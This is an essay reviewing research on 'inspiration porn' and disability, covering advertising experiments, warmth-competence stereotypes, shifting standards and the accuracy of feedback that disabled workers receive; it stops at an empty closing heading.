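*Does "inspiration porn" inspire?* (Shelton and Waddell, 2021) reports an online experiment with 472 people that tested whether viewers respond to a model's achievement or impairment. The model in each advertisement was either disabled or not, and either performed a highly challenging physical task or did nothing challenging. Some advertisements showed a man and others a woman. If viewers admired only the achievement, the hard task should have improved their response whoever performed it. If they were responding to the impairment, they should have responded more favorably to a disabled model even without the task.

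Advertisements with disabled models were more effective. A statistical analysis suggested that they worked by giving viewers a sense of meaning and the physical signs of "elevation", psychologists' term for the uplifted feeling of witnessing something admirable. In their abstract, Shelton and Waddell attribute the gain to the model's disability and do not mention one from the difficulty of the task. This fits the critics' suspicion that audiences find disabled people moving whatever they are doing. But the experiment concerned how viewers felt and what they thought of the advertisement. Viewers could feel uplifted by a climber whether they thought she was very good or thought she was poor but brave to try.

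Young believed that nondisabled viewers get something more selfish from these images, namely relief that their own lives are not worse. In *The Only Disability in Life Is a Bad Attitude*, Lee, Lein and colleagues (2024) showed 800 American Facebook users, half conservative and half liberal, three real posts of the kind critics call inspiration porn and asked how the posts would make them feel. About 44 percent said they would probably feel inspired. Only 15 percent said they would probably feel lucky, and 54 percent thought they were unlikely to feel that way. Fewer than 4 percent expected to feel manipulated.

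These answers count somewhat against Young's account, although not everyone would admit in a survey to thinking "I felt lucky not to be him." Two of the three posts also make the answers hard to interpret. One was about a restaurant server who helped a disabled customer, and the other was about a high school quarterback who took a girl with Down syndrome to the prom. Respondents who felt inspired by these may have been admiring the server and the quarterback. Only the third post, which paired a wheelchair basketball player with a slogan about bad attitudes, clearly focused on the disabled person.

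### Liking the advertisement

Marketing researchers have run many more experiments than disability scholars, mainly to find out whether disabled models help or hurt sales. Nordqvist (2026), in *Fashion ads featuring models with disabilities performed better*, reports on ten experiments by Jiaqian Wang and Chuang Wei, who measured clicks, attitudes to brands and brand choices. Advertisements with disabled people generally did better.

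Cossu, Estes and Vosgerau (2026), in *Beyond Visibility*, extended this to other products in nine studies, preregistering their predictions and methods. They used photographs of disabled models and copies edited to add the missing arm or remove the wheelchair. In one study, 302 Americans chose between two shower gels, knowing that one participant would receive two bottles of the gel they picked, and 58 percent chose the brand with the disabled model. In another, visitors to a university gym took a free energy drink from one of two boxes, each below a poster. The disabled athlete's brand got 60 percent of the choices people made alone and 68 percent of those they made in front of a research assistant. This difference was not significant, so a wish to look good in front of others explains little, if any, of the preference.

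Earlier findings were less consistent. Cossu and colleagues cite an experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues in which using a disabled model made no difference to young adults but lowered older adults' opinion of the advertisement and the brand.

In another of their studies, 401 people rated an advertisement for a financial company on scales from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50.6 when the model had both arms and 58.8 when she was missing one, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Cossu and colleagues argue that people reward the brand because they believe it supports disabled people's place in society. Ratings of how far the company promoted inclusion rose by 1.77 standard deviations, far more than liking did. These inclusion ratings reflect well on the company, but the researchers did not ask participants whether the woman in the picture would be good at managing money.

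Two further studies tested how a portrayal can weaken the effect. In the first, 398 people read an advertisement for a new television series, "The Life of Emma", whose lead character was either a single mother or a woman with a disability. The advertisement described her either as "strong and social", with a nice life, or as "vulnerable and lonely", without a nice life. With the strong description, ratings of the advertisement and the brand were 53.4 for the disabled character and 38.7 for the single mother, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. With the vulnerable description, the difference was only 0.17 standard deviations and was not significant. The suffering narrative therefore seems to lose advertisers the goodwill they would otherwise get from including disabled people. However, the evidence that the two descriptions had different effects is weak (p = 0.047), and the study compared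 the disabled woman with a single mother rather than with the same woman without a disability.

The next study was about tokenism, the practice of including someone mainly to be seen to include them. Cossu and colleagues noticed that Gucci won praise for a campaign with Ellie Goldstein, a model with Down syndrome, while Victoria's Secret drew anger for advertising Sofia Jirau as its "first model with Down Syndrome". They invented a perfume brand whose model was autistic. Learning of her autism from a news item raised participants' opinion of the advertisement and the brand by 0.44 standard deviations. The advantage disappeared when the advertisement itself announced her autism. Both groups knew that the model was autistic, so the brand seems to have lost credit by drawing attention to it.

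The "strong and social" character has friends and a pleasant life, but nothing in her description suggests that she triumphed over anything, so hers is not quite an inspiration story. This means an advertiser can show a disabled person in an ordinary role, without a heroic story, and still help the brand.

### Looking for harm

A 2024 experiment tested something closer to what critics mean by inspiration porn. Its 296 participants saw either a control image or a picture of a visibly disabled person doing physical activity, with a short motivational caption. The researchers expected the captioned picture to strengthen people's beliefs that society is fair and that everyone gets what they deserve, reduce their support for disability policies, and make them more likely to see disabled people as sources of inspiration. They also looked for effects on prejudice, dehumanization (seeing people as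 less than fully human), and support for the medical and social models of disability.

Almost none of this happened. The only effect the researchers reported was an increase in dehumanization. That would be a serious harm if it is real, and it fits the critics' complaint that such pictures turn people into objects, although it is strange to find it alongside admiration. But the researchers had listed it as an exploratory hypothesis, and it was one of about eight outcomes. If a picture has no effect on any of eight unrelated outcomes, there is still about a one in three chance that at least one will cross the usual 5 percent threshold. The lack of other effects is not conclusive either, because with roughly 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed changes as small as those in the Scope trial.

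The University of Michigan's *‘Inspiration Porn’ Media Portrayals Can Reinforce Harmful Stereotypes for Disabled Athletes* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its headline. It is a brief notice, without figures, of research on how marketers present disabled athletes. The underlying paper is Jang and Kwak's *Beyond Inspiration Porn*, which Kwak (2026) lists among publications from 2025. Its subtitle names brand authenticity and community support as outcomes of message framing. Brand authenticity is a judgment of the advertiser. Community support may matter a good deal to disabled athletes, but people can support a community without thinking its members capable, as the injustice text in the Scope trial demonstrated. Neither outcome alone could show that a stereotype about ability had become stronger.

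The notice also describes the portrayals as emphasizing hardship over achievement, whereas the Scope text about the athlete focused more on achievement. The two pieces of research may therefore be compatible, because stories of achievement may raise judged competence a little while stories of hardship do not. That would match the findings on Emma and on the injustice text, but no experiment has yet compared how the two kinds of story affect judgments of the same athlete's ability.

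### What disabled people think of the word "inspiring"

Disabled people disagree about whether they want others to find them inspiring, and not only in their reactions to Channel 4's film. Nicks and colleagues cite research by the English Federation of Disability Sport in which disabled people had mixed views of "superhuman" and "hero" but saw "inspiring" as a positive word for disabled athletes.

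Nicks and colleagues also held a workshop with five disabled people while designing their messages. All five expected the "superhuman" text to improve attitudes. One said it would show that disabled people "don't need to be looked down on". Another knew that many disabled people would rather be seen as human than as superhuman, but had found Channel 4's campaign positive because it recognized what disabled people had achieved. Five people are too few to generalize from, but their prediction was more accurate than that of Scope's staff.

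The survey by Lee and colleagues included 49 disabled people who had no disabled relatives or close friends. Of these, 51 percent said that the Facebook posts would probably inspire them, compared with 39 percent of people who had no personal connection with disability. In the disabled group, 39 percent said that they would probably share the posts, compared with 16 percent in the other group. With only 49 people, the 51 percent figure could be off by about 14 points in either direction, so it is safer to conclude that disabled people are not noticeably more hostile to such posts than others are. Lee and colleagues regard the posts as harmful but suggest that some disabled people may find them uplifting.

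People can enjoy an inspiring post without wanting to be the subject of one. A disabled man might share the picture of the basketball player because he plays basketball himself, but be furious when a stranger congratulates him on buying bread. Adam Pearson, an actor and disability campaigner whom Kelly quotes, calls this kind of portrayal "just an easy way of displaying disability to the wider public". He is objecting to laziness, and someone who likes the word "inspiring" could agree with him.

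Much of the disagreement probably arises because people are praised for different things. The English Federation of Disability Sport asked about athletes, who have done something most people cannot. Young objected to an award for going to school and watching television. An athlete who welcomes being called inspiring and a shopper who resents it could both believe that praise should be for something one has done.

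### The missing experiment on a person's work

None of these experiments measures how an inspiration narrative affects the assessment of a named person's work. The participants in the Scope trial read about individuals but then judged disabled people in general. Cossu and colleagues told some of their participants that "acclaimed disabled actress Lily Thompson" would play Emma, then asked them about the advertisement and the company behind the series, but not about Thompson's acting ability.

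A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Three groups of engineers could grade the same set of calculations by Ines Duarte, with planted errors, and explain their grades. Before grading, one group would read a plain note about her career, another would read that she uses a wheelchair, and the third would read that she uses a wheelchair and is an inspiration to the whole office. If the third group gave different grades from the second, or found fewer errors, the inspiring story would be responsible, because both groups would know about the wheelchair.

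The existing experiments do not support a confident prediction. The Scope trial suggests that a story about real achievement might make the engineers think slightly better of Ines. An inspiring story about her smile might have no such effect, or might make them reluctant to criticize her. They could also raise her grade while reading her calculations less carefully. That would seem to benefit her, but any errors they missed would matter if the bridge were built.

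The closest real cases come from sport, where results are public and easy to compare. The University of Montpellier's *Para-athletes* argues that nondisabled people struggle to assess what these athletes can do, expect little of them, and so praise them when they haven't earned it. In the interview study *They Don’t Really Care about my Results*, Paralympic athletes and staff describe how sponsors choose whom to support. The title comes from one athlete, who complained that sponsors would rather sell a life story. Athletes whom nondisabled people find less inspiring have a harder time getting sponsorship, and some athletes say potential sponsors simply pity them.

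This testimony about displacement comes from people who lost money because of it, but sponsorship is a special case. A sponsor pays for publicity, and a moving life story may sell more sports drinks than a fast time in the 400 meters, so the story is arguably one of the qualifications. An engineering firm can't justify judging a designer this way, because a difficult childhood doesn't make the designer's bridges safer.

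## Why can disabled people be admired and still be judged less competent?

People can admire a disabled person's courage, effort or good nature while thinking little of that person's ability, because these are separate judgments. When psychologists ask how society sees wheelchair users, people usually say it sees them as brave and likeable but not very competent. The gap in judged competence between disabled and nondisabled people can shrink or disappear when people read about a particular disabled person and know how well that person is doing.

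### Warmth and competence

In 2002 the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues proposed the stereotype content model, which explains why so many stereotypes are partly flattering. On their account, people judge a social group on two dimensions. Warmth is whether its members mean well, and competence is whether they are able to do what they intend. Meyer and Asbrock (2018), in *Disabled or Cyborg*, describe the four combinations and the emotions that go with them:

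| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | Pity and sympathy (older people, physically disabled people) | Admiration and pride (the middle class) |
| **Low warmth** | Disgust and contempt (homeless people, people addicted to drugs) | Envy and jealousy (rich people, bankers) |

According to the model, people infer a group's competence mainly from its status, and its warmth from whether it competes with them. Wu and Fiske (2019) apply this to disabled people in *Disability's Incompetent-but-Warm Stereotype Guides Selective Empathy*. Others tend to see disabled people as low in status, and therefore less able, but also as cooperative, and therefore friendly. They also assume, at least at first, that disabled people are not to blame for their position. People readily pity someone they see as friendly, badly off and blameless.

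Surveys in 15 countries, including the United States, India, Kenya and Sweden, have found that respondents rate disabled people high in warmth and low in competence. In many of these countries the ratings resembled those of older people, and in a few they resembled those of children. Wu and Fiske object that people who hold this stereotype infer a mental limitation from a physical one.

They also distinguish pity from empathy, because pity requires the other person to stay in a lower position. This would explain why people both help and avoid disabled people. Someone may donate to an institution for disabled people but sit farther away from a disabled stranger and end the conversation early.

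The model explains pity better than admiration. In it, people admire only groups that seem both warm and competent, and disabled people fall into a different category. But audiences plainly do admire disabled people, so the model is incomplete.

### Courage and effort

Several French psychologists think that part of the explanation is a third dimension besides warmth and competence, made up of courage and perseverance. In *Women with disabilities*, De Bosscher and Delelis asked 232 first-year university students how the professional world generally sees men, women or people of unspecified gender, with or without a wheelchair. Each student rated one group on nine traits. The students said that wheelchair users are seen as less competent than other people but warmer and more courageous, with the largest difference in courage. Wheelchair users' highest rating was for courage and their lowest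 was for competence, while people without disabilities were rated highest on competence.

Gender made little difference to the ratings of wheelchair users, but the students thought that people in the professional world see nondisabled men as more competent than nondisabled women.

With a third dimension, someone can admire a disabled person and still have a low estimate of the person's ability. But the students reported what they believed other people think, so a student who considers employers unfair to wheelchair users could give the same answers as one who shares the employers' view.

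Rohmer and Louvet (2012), in *Utilité sociale et réussite universitaire d'étudiants ayant ou non des incapacités motrices*, asked instead for direct impressions of one person. In their first study, 174 students in Strasbourg read about Philippe, a 25-year-old who was studying electronics. Half of them read that a traffic accident had left him paraplegic and that he used a wheelchair. Some also read that he was among the best students in his year, others that he had failed his exams several times, and the rest learned nothing about his results. They then rated him on six-point scales:

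| Philippe's results | Competence, no disability | Competence, wheelchair user | Effort, no disability | Effort, wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the best | 4.99 | 4.86 | 4.57 | 5.43 |
| Not mentioned | 4.55 | 4.15 | 4.47 | 5.20 |
| Repeated failures | 2.38 | 3.22 | 3.07 | 3.98 |

Readers credited the wheelchair user with more effort whatever his results, but on the whole they did not think him less competent. When they knew nothing about his results, they rated his competence 0.40 points lower, but with only about 29 readers for each version, that difference could easily be chance. When he was among the best, the difference nearly vanished. When he was failing, they rated him considerably more competent than the Philippe who did not use a wheelchair and had the same failures, and that difference is too large to attribute to chance. They may have blamed his circumstances for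 the failures or been reluctant to judge him harshly.

Participants rated disabled people higher for courage and effort in both studies, but lower for competence only in the study about groups. Rohmer and Louvet warn that their choice of subject may have helped Philippe, since people can easily imagine a wheelchair user working in electronics.

### What praise for effort implies

Praise for effort can imply a lack of ability because people use both to explain the same success. A rough formula shows how:

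Result = ability + effort − obstacles

If two students get the same grade and face the same obstacles, the one who tried harder must have less ability. "She works so hard" can therefore be a polite way of calling a student slow. The inference fails when the obstacles differ. A student who can't get her wheelchair into half of the laboratories may need extra effort to keep up, and that effort isn't evidence of lower ability. What praise for her effort implies about her ability depends on whether the person giving it has considered this obstacle.

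Philippe's readers apparently took obstacles into account. When he was successful, they rated him 0.86 points higher on effort if he used a wheelchair than if he didn't, but only 0.13 points lower on competence. If they had treated effort as a substitute for ability, his competence rating should have fallen much further.

Rohmer and Louvet's second study reversed the procedure by telling 185 students which traits Philippe's teacher had supposedly ticked on a list and asking how likely he was to succeed in his studies. On a seven-point scale, they rated his chances at 5.24 when the teacher had described him as competent, 4.87 when described as hardworking and brave, and 4.25 when described as nice. A recommendation that stresses effort therefore helps a student somewhat less than one that stresses competence, but much more than one that stresses niceness. The study found no clear evidence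 that this order depended on whether Philippe was disabled.

The students also gave the wheelchair user better chances overall, 5.03 against 4.54. Rohmer and Louvet suggest that people feel some pressure to judge a disadvantaged person favorably, especially when their answer has no consequences. They suggest there may also be a "rebound effect", in which a disabled person who reaches university seems exceptional because people don't expect it. The low expectation that critics find behind inspiration narratives would then help him.

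Rohmer and Louvet still conclude that people known mainly for their effort are at a disadvantage in a job market that rewards performance. The gap of 0.37 points between the competent and the hardworking Philippe modestly supports this. But the conclusion is about employers, while the participants were students, who rated the disabled man's prospects more highly. Hiring experiments would test it better.

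De Bosscher and Delelis argue more broadly that crediting disabled people's successes to courage instead of skill helps justify the existing order, because it gives everyone some good quality while the same people keep the good jobs. That is a reasonable reading of a stereotype in which courage ranks first and competence last. But they did not ask respondents to explain a disabled person's success, so their results cannot show that people explain success in this way.

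### Benevolent prejudice

Psychologists call a prejudice benevolent when someone feels kindly toward a group but sees its members as people to protect rather than rely on. People may never notice this prejudice in themselves because it feels like goodwill. Friedman's *Mapping Ableism* describes research by Makas in which nondisabled people thought a positive attitude to disability meant being nice and helpful, while disabled people thought it meant defending their civil rights and treating them like anyone else.

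In *Le paternalisme organisationnel et l'employabilité des personnes ayant des incapacités*, Beaton, Kabano and colleagues (2018) tried to measure such attitudes at work. They interviewed three disabled people with work experience, wrote 25 statements and asked 266 nondisabled students in Canada how much they agreed with them. The answers fell into two groups. The first, which Beaton and colleagues call misplaced benevolence, included "Disabled people must be admired", "Disabled people must be protected" and admiration for the courage of those who venture into the job market. The second, misplaced authority, included the belief that employers should watch disabled employees more closely and give them easy tasks.

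Students who agreed that it is impressive when a disabled employee's work is as good as a nondisabled employee's also tended to want closer supervision of disabled employees. The statement therefore fit with misplaced authority, even though it sounds like the inspiration narrative.

Some of the students later assessed Claude Ouellette, an invented applicant for a job sorting waste at a recycling company, whose résumé included a photograph of him in his wheelchair. Thirty-three of them believed the job was in an ordinary workplace. In this group, students who scored higher on misplaced benevolence thought he was warmer (a correlation of 0.31), though the job did not call for warmth, and did not think he was less competent. Students who scored higher on misplaced authority thought he was less competent (−0.35) and less suited to the job (−0.51).

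The sample was so small that the link between benevolence and warmth is barely distinguishable from chance. The results are still slight evidence against the idea that everyone who admires disabled people for working secretly thinks they are incapable. But the two attitudes often went together (0.46), so admirers were more likely than other people to also hold the controlling beliefs.

Friedman found a different split in tests that about 345,000 nondisabled people had taken on a research website. When asked directly, 61 percent said they had no preference between disabled and nondisabled people, but 80 percent favored nondisabled people on an implicit association test like the one in the Scope trial. Friedman concludes that most of them mean well but are prejudiced without admitting it. The implicit test does not fully support that conclusion, because thoughts of illness or accidents may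 lead some people to pair symbols of disability with bad words. The test also did not measure how people judge anyone's competence.

### Different impairments and different tasks

"Warm but incompetent" is a poor description of how people see many disabled people. Jones (2025), in *'Disabled joy is resistance'*, points out that the studies behind the phrase mostly asked about wheelchair users and treated them as representative of everyone else. Later research has found a good deal of variation:

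- In four studies, Granjon, Rohmer and colleagues (2024), in *Disability stereotyping is shaped by stigma characteristics*, found that people with invisible disabilities come across as less warm but more competent than people with visible ones.
- Allstadt Torras, Scheel and Dorrough (2023), in *The stereotype content model and mental disorders*, questioned 297 people in Germany, who saw people with alcohol dependence as both less warm and less competent than people with depression or a phobia.
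- Vidal (2022), in *Étude du jugement ambivalent associé aux personnes en situation de handicap intellectuel*, found a pattern close to the French one for wheelchair users. Participants thought people with intellectual disabilities more sociable, moral and persevering than capable or self-assured.

Researchers disagree about the effect of blame. Wu and Fiske report preliminary data in which people who had caused their own disability got lower ratings for warmth and competence. Granjon and colleagues were surprised to find the opposite, that people seemed warmer and more competent when they appeared to have had some control over how their disability began. The newer result rests on more studies, but neither result is certain enough to predict how a manager would judge, for example, an engineer who broke her back skiing.

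Technology also changes the ratings. Meyer and Asbrock asked 314 people in Europe and the United States how others in their country see various groups, on scales from 1 to 5. Physically disabled people with bionic prostheses scored 0.98 points higher for competence than physically disabled people in general, and no lower for warmth. Their competence score was only 0.31 points below that of able-bodied people. But when the questionnaire asked about "cyborgs", with a definition that would cover many users of bionic limbs, the warmth score was more than a point lower, about the same as for homeless people. The word made the group seem threatening rather than likeable, probably partly because of science fiction.

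Meyer and Asbrock expected that more advanced devices would make people seem more competent. In a second study, 87 participants rated photographs of individual men with simple, intermediate or advanced devices. The men's average competence ratings were 3.92, 4.23 and 4.29 respectively, and the differences were not quite statistically significant. The men with the simplest devices were still rated close to 4, which meant "to a great extent". People may have a low opinion of a group and still think well of an individual member.

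The first study's results have another possible explanation. "Physically disabled people" includes people with far more extensive impairments than a missing hand, so some participants may have been comparing two kinds of impairment rather than two kinds of device. The competence score also combined "competent" with "competitive" and "independent". A prosthesis can make someone more independent, in the sense of needing less help, without making anyone think they are better at their job.

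Much of the research does not separate opinions of disabled people's ability from beliefs about the barriers they face. De Bosscher and Delelis measured competence with the words "competitive", "efficient" and "productive". Someone could reasonably think that a wheelchair user gets less done in a day in a badly designed building, and the questionnaire would count this as a low opinion of her competence. In an experiment with 111 students, *Influence de l'accessibilité* (Soetemans and Jackson, 2022) described a person with a mobility, sight or hearing impairment in either an accessible or an inaccessible place. Nondisabled students viewed the person more positively in the accessible place.

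How people judge a disabled applicant also depends on what they believe the job requires. In 2007, Eva Louvet compared judgments of job applicants with and without a motor impairment. Beaton and colleagues cite her study among those in which disabled applicants seem likeable but less competent. They also report that participants rated the disabled applicant less favorably for a job that required a lot of communication with other people, but not for one that required little.

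The participants seem to have had an idea of which jobs suit a disabled person, since a general belief that disabled people are incompetent would have harmed the applicant in both jobs. That idea can still be prejudiced, because although a wheelchair may make it harder to climb scaffolding, it doesn't make it harder to talk to a client. Beaton and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the job and the stereotype of disabled people, whom participants did not picture taking a full part in social and professional life.

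The surveys show that pity, admiration and doubts about competence often occur together, but the doubts could come from beliefs about stairs, productivity or particular jobs instead of suffering or inspiration narratives. None of these researchers tested whether showing participants a pitying or inspiring story first changed their ratings.

### Shifting standards

Even an assessment of the work itself can mislead, because words like "good" have no fixed standard. Someone who calls a child a good swimmer doesn't mean that she would keep up with a good adult swimmer. The psychologists Monica Biernat and Melvin Manis, with T. E. Nelson, proposed in 1991 that stereotypes work similarly, with people judging a member of a group against what they expect of that group. Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment* gives the example of a woman who seems more aggressive than a comparable man because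 people expect less aggression from women.

The effect appears when researchers ask people for both a verbal rating and a numerical estimate. Psychologists writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describe people who rated women and men as equally "tall" but estimated that the men were taller in feet. In *Failure and Shifting Standards*, Villicana, Fabros and colleagues summarize a more harmful case, in which people may call a woman's math performance "better" than a man's identical performance but estimate that her math grades are lower.

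A simple formula captures the idea:

Rating = (performance − group expectation) / spread

The spread is how much the assessor thinks members of the group usually differ. Suppose Ines Duarte, the invented bridge engineer who uses a wheelchair, and her nondisabled colleague Tom Reed each check a set of calculations containing 20 planted errors. Their manager expects a nondisabled engineer to find 14 errors and a disabled engineer to find 10, and he assumes a spread of 2 for both groups. He calls a rating of 1 "good", 2 "very good" and 3 "outstanding".

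| Case | Engineer | Errors found | Calculation | The manager's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal work | Tom | 18 | (18 − 14) / 2 = 2 | very good |
| Unequal work | Ines | 14 | (14 − 10) / 2 = 2 | very good |
| Equal work | Tom | 16 | (16 − 14) / 2 = 1 | good |
| Equal work | Ines | 16 | (16 − 10) / 2 = 3 | outstanding |

Both engineers get the same "very good", although Ines missed six errors and Tom only two. Another employer who reads the two references would think the engineers equally reliable. Ines would not learn that she had missed more errors than Tom.

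When Ines and Tom do equal work, Ines gets higher praise. But the manager has no reason to predict that she will find more errors than Tom in the next file. If he goes only by what he has seen, he will predict 16 for both. If he gives equal weight to what he has seen and what he expected, he will predict 15 for Tom and 13 for Ines. So he can sincerely call Ines outstanding and still give the difficult bridge to Tom.

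In *Shifting Standards and Stereotype-Based Judgments* (1994), Biernat and Manis showed the effect in four studies, using stereotypes about men's and women's competence and verbal ability and about Black and White people's athletic ability. None of these stereotypes concerned disability, but *An experimental investigation into judgment and behavioral implications of disability-based stereotypes* reports evidence of shifting standards in simulated work decisions about disabled people.

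The ratings of Philippe only partly fit the formula. If readers expected less of a wheelchair user, his failures should have looked less bad, and they did. But his success should also have looked like a stronger sign of competence, and it didn't. Sympathy for a struggling student would explain both results at least as well.

### Three ways a narrative could displace an assessment

An assessor who sees a disabled person through a story of suffering or inspiration could fail to assess their work professionally. The assessor could judge the person's character instead of their skill, hold the work to a lower standard, or give the story the space and attention that the work needed. Each of these needs separate evidence, because an assessor could do one without the others.

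If someone asks whether Ines can lead a design team and an assessor answers that she is brave, he has substituted character for skill. There is fairly good evidence that people readily credit disabled people with courage, effort and warmth, even when a job does not call for warmth. The evidence that these traits *replace* a judgment of skill is weak. In the studies by De Bosscher and Delelis, Rohmer and Louvet, and Beaton and colleagues, participants rated every trait on a scale, so they rated a person's competence even if they had also praised his courage. A better test would be to let assessors write freely and see whether they mention the person's skills.

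Experiments provide strong evidence that people apply lower standards based on gender and race, but much less evidence that they do so based on disability. Inflated feedback to disabled workers would be consistent with lower standards, but it could also come from a wish to be kind. It is also uncertain whether the suffering and inspiration narratives lower the standard. Silverman and colleagues' blindness simulations made people expect less of blind people, which suggests that imagining hardship could lower it. In the Scope trial, the story about the "superhuman" athlete barely changed the share of people who would expect as much from disabled people as from others.

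The claim that a disabled person's story takes space and attention away from their work is perhaps the most intuitive, but it has the least evidence behind it. If a reference is limited to 300 words and the manager spends 200 on Ines's accident and her smile, he has 100 left for her bridges. A hurried reader may also remember the accident and skim the rest. But many references have no strict limit, and a manager who enjoys telling Ines's story might write a longer letter. None of the experiments on warmth, effort or shifting standards measured what assessors left out or failed to read. The closest evidence is the Paralympic athletes' complaint about life stories, which concerns only sponsorship. Researchers could easily study what assessors write by collecting real references and counting how many sentences in each concern the person's work.

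## Do disabled workers and students get accurate feedback?

Disabled workers and students do not always get accurate feedback. In some laboratory experiments, people gave a disabled person kinder feedback than they gave a nondisabled person for the same poor work. Other experiments did not find this, and one found harsher judgments. The feedback seems to depend a lot on whether the person judging the work has anything to lose by being too generous.

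### The norm to be kind

Many people feel that they ought to be gentle with disabled people. Psychologists call this social pressure the norm to be kind, and it can make feedback more favorable than the performance deserves. Hastorf, Northcraft and Picciotto tested this in *Helping the Handicapped* (1979). A confederate, someone secretly working for the experimenters, gave the same scripted, below-average performance for all participants. Those who believed that the confederate was disabled gave more favorable feedback than those who did not.

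Low expectations could also produce kinder feedback, since an assessor with a shifting standard may praise mediocre work sincerely. Hastorf and colleagues ruled out this explanation. Researchers can distinguish low expectations from a norm to be kind by comparing what people expect of disabled and nondisabled people with how they respond to the work. If people expect the same of both groups, a poor performance should disappoint them equally, so low expectations can't explain the kinder feedback. A teacher with low expectations misjudges a weak essay, while a teacher who follows the norm to be kind knows that it is weak and doesn't tell the student.

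In a 2005 laboratory experiment, the worker's performance was extremely poor in every condition. Raters gave higher marks for the task when the worker had a disability, whatever its type. They were also more generous when they thought the worker was not to blame for becoming disabled, which fits the earlier finding that people pity those who seem blameless. But work this bad is rare, and the experiment doesn't show whether raters would also inflate their marks for an average employee.

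Politeness may not be the only reason people judge disabled people kindly. In Rohmer and Louvet's study, readers rated a failing student as more competent if he used a wheelchair, although he was fictional and would never see their ratings. The readers may have wanted to think of themselves as fair or generous.

### Experiments that found no kindness

An experiment by Gibbons and colleagues in 1980 found nearly the opposite result for poor work. *The Impact of Subordinate Disability on Leader-Member Exchange Relationships* (Colella and Varma, 2001) describes how participants judged a woman who solved anagrams, either on crutches or not. They rated her more favorably with crutches than without when she did well, but less favorably with crutches when she did badly.

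One explanation is that people feel both sympathy and aversion toward disabled people. They dislike this conflict, so they resolve it by exaggerating whichever feeling the situation favors. Good work brings out sympathy, and bad work brings out aversion. If this is right, disabled workers should be praised too highly for their successes and criticized too harshly for their failures.

*Coworker reactions to a partner with a physical disability* (Randall, 1998) tested both theories and two others. Each of 198 students worked on tasks with a woman who did or did not appear to be paraplegic, who succeeded or failed, and who was pleasant or unpleasant. The students then evaluated her and said how much they wanted to work with her again. None of the four theories fit the results. If the norm to be kind were strong and general, it should have appeared in the students' reactions to partners who failed,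 although the study did not exactly repeat the 1979 experiment.

In a more realistic test, Colella and Varma hired 85 students for a real temporary job, sticking address labels on brochures for 90 minutes. A rigged coin toss always made the student the supervisor of a coworker, who was an actor and in some cases used a wheelchair. Afterward the supervisor learned that the coworker had done better than either 85 percent or 35 percent of people in the job, and rated their working relationship on a scale from 7 to 35. Among the low-performing coworkers, the average rating was 19.85 for those in wheelchairs and 17.95 for the others. This difference fits the norm to be kind, but disability did not significantly change the effect of performance on the ratings. The students also rated the relationship rather than the work, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about feedback on work.

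### When the assessor has something to lose

Gibbons and colleagues concluded from a series of experiments that general sympathy prevails only when the encounter matters little to the person judging. For example, people risk nothing by praising a stranger's anagrams, but they might lose a good deal if their own bonus depends on the stranger's work.

*The impact of ratee's disability on performance judgments and choice as partner* (Colella, DeNisi and Varma, 1998) examined this in a laboratory, where students rated three confederates who differed in disability. The study separately measured how students rated each person's past work, how well they expected the person to do in future, and whether they would choose the person as a partner. The separation is useful because a student can rate past work generously to be polite, but choosing a partner means relying on how well that person will perform.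 In some cases, the student's own reward depended on the partner's performance.

Participants were less likely to choose a disabled person as a partner than a nondisabled person who had previously done equally well. The bias appeared when their own reward was at stake and the disability seemed a poor fit for the task. A disabled person can therefore receive fair or even generous comments on a finished task and still be less likely to be chosen as a partner for the next one.

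A year later, Colella and Varma found a similar split in *Disability-Job Fit Stereotypes and the Evaluation of Persons with Disabilities at Work* (1999). Raters watched videotapes of people working, some of whom had a disability. The disability did not affect how they rated the performance they saw. But when it was one that people think unsuited to the job, it affected the raters' expectations of future performance and their recommendations about training, even though they had just watched evidence against the stereotype.

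Colella and Varma's 2001 paper also includes a study of real workplaces, where supervisors face the consequences of their judgments. It covered 41 supervisors and 220 of their subordinates, 32 of whom were disabled, at four American electronics and telecommunications organizations. This study and the one with the labeling job both measured ingratiation, which means trying to be liked, for example by flattering the boss, agreeing with her or doing her favors.

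| Setting | Subordinate's behavior | Disabled | Not disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling job | Ingratiating | 24.05 | 21.36 |
| Labeling job | Neutral | 19.45 | 20.91 |
| Real workplaces | More ingratiating | 26.32 | 26.97 |
| Real workplaces | Less ingratiating | 20.71 | 23.67 |

The figures are supervisors' average ratings of the relationship, and disabled and nondisabled subordinates differ significantly only in the first and last rows. In the labeling job, the students were especially warm toward a friendly coworker in a wheelchair. In the real workplaces, disabled employees who flattered more were rated only about as highly as their colleagues, and those who flattered less were rated almost three points lower.

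A simple comparison would not have shown this. Across all 220 pairs, disability had almost no correlation with the supervisor's rating (−0.02), because disabled employees made more effort to be liked. Colella and Varma conclude that such efforts matter more for disabled employees than for others. The study included only 32 disabled employees, so this needs confirming. If this is right, some disabled people get normal ratings from their bosses by doing extra work that has nothing to do with the job.

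### Why equal ratings don't prove accuracy

Most research finds that disabled and nondisabled employees receive similar performance ratings, according to *Disability at Work and the Performance Paradox*. Yet many employers presume that disabled workers are less productive, as *The Participation of People with Disabilities in the Workplace* points out in a review of employers' concerns. The similar ratings could mean that employers are wrong about productivity, or that supervisors are too kind to write down what they think. A rough equation shows why the ratings alone cannot decide:

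Gap in ratings = gap in actual performance + kindness − harshness

A gap of zero between the ratings of disabled and non-disabled employees could mean that both groups worked equally well and supervisors rated them honestly. It could also mean that disabled employees worked slightly worse and supervisors were kind, or that they worked slightly better and supervisors were harsh. Experiments with scripted performances are artificial, but they are valuable because they hold actual performance equal, so any difference in ratings has to come from the rater.

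Not every study finds equal ratings. Dwertmann and Boehm studied pairs of supervisors and subordinates, in research reviewed by Beatty, Baldridge and colleagues in *On the Treatment of Persons with Disabilities in Organizations*. Performance ratings were lower when only one of the two was disabled than when both or neither were. The effect was stronger when the disabled person was the supervisor. A low opinion of disabled subordinates could not explain this stronger effect, but friction between people who see each other as different might.

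Cabo and Sim (2020), in *Differences in Perceptions of Disabled Applicants and Employees*, predicted that people would appraise disabled employees' performance more harshly, especially if the disability was mental, but they did not find this. Overall, the evidence includes inflated, unchanged and lower ratings, so I would not trust any estimate of the average error in a disabled employee's annual review.

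### Do people think kinder feedback is right?

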